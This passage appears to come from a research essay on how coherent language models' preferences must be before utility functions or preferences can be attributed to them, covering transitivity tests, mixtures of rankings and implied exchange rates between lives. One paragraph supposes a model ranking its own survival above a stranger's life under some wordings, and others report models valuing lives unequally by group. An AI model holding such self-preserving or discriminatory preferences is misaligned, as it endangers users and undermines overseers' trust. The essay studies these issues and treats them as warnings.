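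Surveys of language models usually measure how often pairwise choices are intransitive, which none of these figures measures. The best figures for people come from the gambling experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, in which only two of 54 data sets significantly violated the triangle condition. That experiment used five gambles at a time, and five gambles are far easier to rank consistently than 500 unrelated outcomes.

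A model should also be compared with individual people, not with a crowd. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that it took three rankings to fit human answers to dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. The ranking with the most weight (59%) tended to favor children and pregnant women, while another (26%) tended to favor doctors and executives. Those answers came from many people, so the conflict between the rankings doesn't show that any one person was incoherent.

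Even with the right data, the human standard is questionable. The older participants in the Dutch experiment scored about five points lower than the younger ones, but nobody would conclude that they had fewer desires. We have other evidence that people want things, such as the effort they make to get them. Matching human coherence would remove one objection to attributing preferences to a model, but it wouldn't provide that other evidence.

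### Choosing a standard

The strictest standard allows no violations. It is right for the claim that a utility function reproduces every answer, but too strict for the claim that a model has preferences, because a model could fail it only because we asked more questions. Suppose a model with a fixed ranking has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting any given pair wrong. On the 45 pairs among ten outcomes, it has a 99.6% chance of making no mistakes. On the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, the same model's chance is about four in a million.

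A more reasonable standard requires the utility function to fit the choices well and no rival to explain them better. Some models fail this standard. *Multiple latent orderings* tested seven models and rejected a single ranking with equal noise for nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. When the researchers held out entire pairs, a mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted the missing choices at least as well as a single ranking, and often better.

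The test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fit allows such violations, so the rejection doesn't rule out that model. The majority cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a stronger counterexample, because the model can't produce such a cycle.

The main weakness of the best-fit standard is that its result depends on which alternative explanations researchers test. A more flexible alternative can also fit better by a margin too small to matter. And if a mixture of rankings fits best, that undermines the claim that the model has one utility function but not the claim that it has preferences. Only a different kind of explanation, such as alphabetical order or a habit of repeating popular answers, would undermine the claim that it has preferences.

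Whether a model's answers are coherent enough depends on what the attribution is for. Wang and colleagues give three reasons to study models' preferences: deploying models, aligning them with what people want, and deciding how people and AI systems should live together, including whether models have welfare.

Someone who wants to predict a model's choices needs a low error rate on the kind of choice they care about. An average error rate of 6% may be fine for guessing which task a model will pick, but not if all the errors concern the subject the model will advise on.

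I think a safety warning requires much less coherence than a reassurance does. Suppose a model ranks its own survival above a stranger's life under three of ten wordings. No single utility function describes this well, but the finding is still alarming because users may use any of those three wordings. A perfectly coherent and benign ranking under one wording doesn't show that the model is safe under the others. Wang and colleagues also point out that unstable preferences could themselves be dangerous by exposing an AI system to exploitation.

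Judging a model's welfare requires knowing which of two outcomes would be better for it, if anything is good or bad for it. Chen, Lanier and Quah propose a test for human consumers in which, roughly, one option is robustly preferred to another if every utility function that fits the data well enough ranks it at least as high. They used it to estimate how much more of other drinks American households would need to make up for a 25% cut in soda, and three indices gave broadly similar answers. The same method would let researchers make some comparisons on a model's behalf while leaving others open, but it can't establish that the model has welfare.

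One objection to judging coherence by purpose is that whether a model has preferences shouldn't depend on what we want to know. That seems right, but the purpose only determines how precisely we need to know those preferences and which errors we can ignore. If the rational-pattern account is correct, whether the model has preferences depends on what best explains its behaviour.

### Hard cases

The model with the kayak cycle fails only the strictest standard. The three rankings that tie for best disagree only about the order of the kayak, the horse and the storage account. The fall in poverty is therefore robustly preferred to the kayak, but the kayak is not robustly preferred to the horse. We can attribute the first preference to the model and withhold judgement on the second.

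Suppose the 172 outcomes in the last row of the table are all numbers of lives saved in different groups, and the model chooses arbitrarily between them. If its answers change when the questions are repeated, it may be indifferent among these outcomes or have no view. If it repeats the same arbitrary answers, it has persistent cycles. Either way, we can attribute to it a ranking of the other 328 outcomes, but not a rate at which it trades lives in one group for lives in another.

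Exchange rates require more precise utilities than rankings do. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. To get figures like this, they fit a curve for each group in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, then find the numbers at which two curves have equal utility. Suppose multiplying the number of lives by ten adds 1 to utility. If one group's curve is too high by 0.22, the exchange rate will be wrong by a factor of 10^0.22, or about 1.7. The same error would barely affect a ranking of outcomes whose utilities run from about −3 to 3.

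The researchers leave out groups whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05, or a typical error of 0.22. This removes curves that fit badly, but it wouldn't necessarily exclude the coin flipper. If a model answers questions about lives at random, its fitted utilities will all be close together, and a nearly flat curve will fit them well. Dividing by that curve's tiny slope can then turn a trivial difference in utility into an enormous exchange rate. For example, if ten times as many lives adds only 0.05 to utility, a difference of 0.1 between two groups implies a rate of 100 to 1. Researchers should report the slope and its uncertainty, and check that the model's direct choices agree with the implied rate.

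A model's answers could be free of cycles under each of two wordings but give exactly opposite rankings. If researchers pool the answers, every pair comes out at 50% and the model looks indifferent about everything. The best explanation, though, is that the model has two rankings and the wording determines which one it uses. That explanation is useful only if researchers can predict which ranking a given wording will produce.

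It also matters whether the change of wording is irrelevant to the choice. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models divide money between themselves and somebody else. Most offered close to an even split, but they kept more when the researchers disguised the task, for instance as a currency exchange. Hiding the other person arguably changes the choice, so a model that cares about fairness could answer differently without being inconsistent. It is harder to justify the systematic changes the researchers found when they switched from the first person to the third.

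Suppose a model ranks all 500 outcomes in a survey with perfect coherence, but the ranking has no influence on which tasks it picks, how hard it works or what it advises. The ranking meets every standard that concerns coherence alone, but it explains only the model's survey answers. The model may only be judging which outcomes are better, as someone might rank paintings they have no wish to own. We therefore have little reason to predict that it will pursue the outcomes it ranks highly, or to think that getting them would benefit it. A ranking that had more cycles but affected several kinds of behaviour would give us better grounds for attributing preferences.

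### Attributing less than one utility function

When a single utility function fits badly, researchers can attribute something more limited, most simply a utility function for one domain. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems needn't have globally coherent preferences, and that developers could deliberately build tools whose preferences are coherent only locally. Some models already seem closer to local coherence. Cook and colleagues found that utility functions explained models' choices better when the models divided money than when they accepted or rejected a series of job offers.

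The disadvantage of separate utility functions for money and for lives is that they don't show how a model would trade one against the other. Defining the domain after seeing the answers would also be a mistake. It would make the attribution worthless, because any complete set of pairwise choices among 500 outcomes contains a perfect ranking of at least nine of them, even if the choices are coin flips. To find one, we can pick any outcome. It must either beat or lose to at least half of the others, so we keep that half and repeat the process with a new pick. The number left goes from 500 to at least 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, which gives nine picks. Each pick either beats all the later ones or loses to all of them, so the nine form a ranking. Researchers should therefore choose the domain in advance or test it on new outcomes.

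We can describe a model with incomplete preferences using a set of utility functions, where the model prefers one outcome to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose one function gives 2 points for each person who learns to read and 1 for each who lives to sixty, and a second function reverses these values. Four new readers get 8 points from the first function and 4 from the second, three new readers get 6 and 3, and three people living to sixty get 3 and 6. The model prefers four new readers to three, but has no preference between either of these and three people living to sixty. Whether this is a good description of the model doesn't depend on whether rational agents must have complete preferences.

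Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. An interval might suit GPT-4o's valuation of a car. GPT-4o valued the car above $1,000 and below $10,000, but when the alternative was $3,000, its choice depended on the order in which the options were listed.

A set of utility functions can't represent a cycle, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function also ranks A above C. Intervals can't represent one either, if a preference requires one interval to lie entirely above the other. The model answers each of the three questions about the kayak, the horse and the storage account the same way every time, so treating them as a gap in its preferences ignores consistent answers. That is a reasonable simplification when the cycle involves only three items, but a poor one when it involves hundreds.

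The remaining option is to attribute a separate utility function to each context, or a mixture of several. Separate functions work well when something identifiable, such as a persona, determines which one applies, but they won't remove all the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings* found significant violations in every combination of model and task even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed.

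A mixture of rankings can describe those remaining conflicts, but it predicts only how often a model will give each answer, not which ranking produced a particular answer. The number of rankings is also uncertain. The researchers allowed at most five and could reliably recover up to four from simulated data. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about whom to sacrifice had an effective number of 4.89 rankings, so a higher limit might have produced more.

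A ranking in a mixture also doesn't necessarily express a set of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, two of its rankings put Denver third, nearly level with New York, while its dominant ranking put Denver 41st out of 50. Denver is the 19th largest. These rankings reflect confusion about a fact, and a model could be just as confused about what an outcome in a preference survey involves. Researchers can test for this by asking the model about the relevant facts, or by supplying them in the prompt and checking whether the rankings converge.
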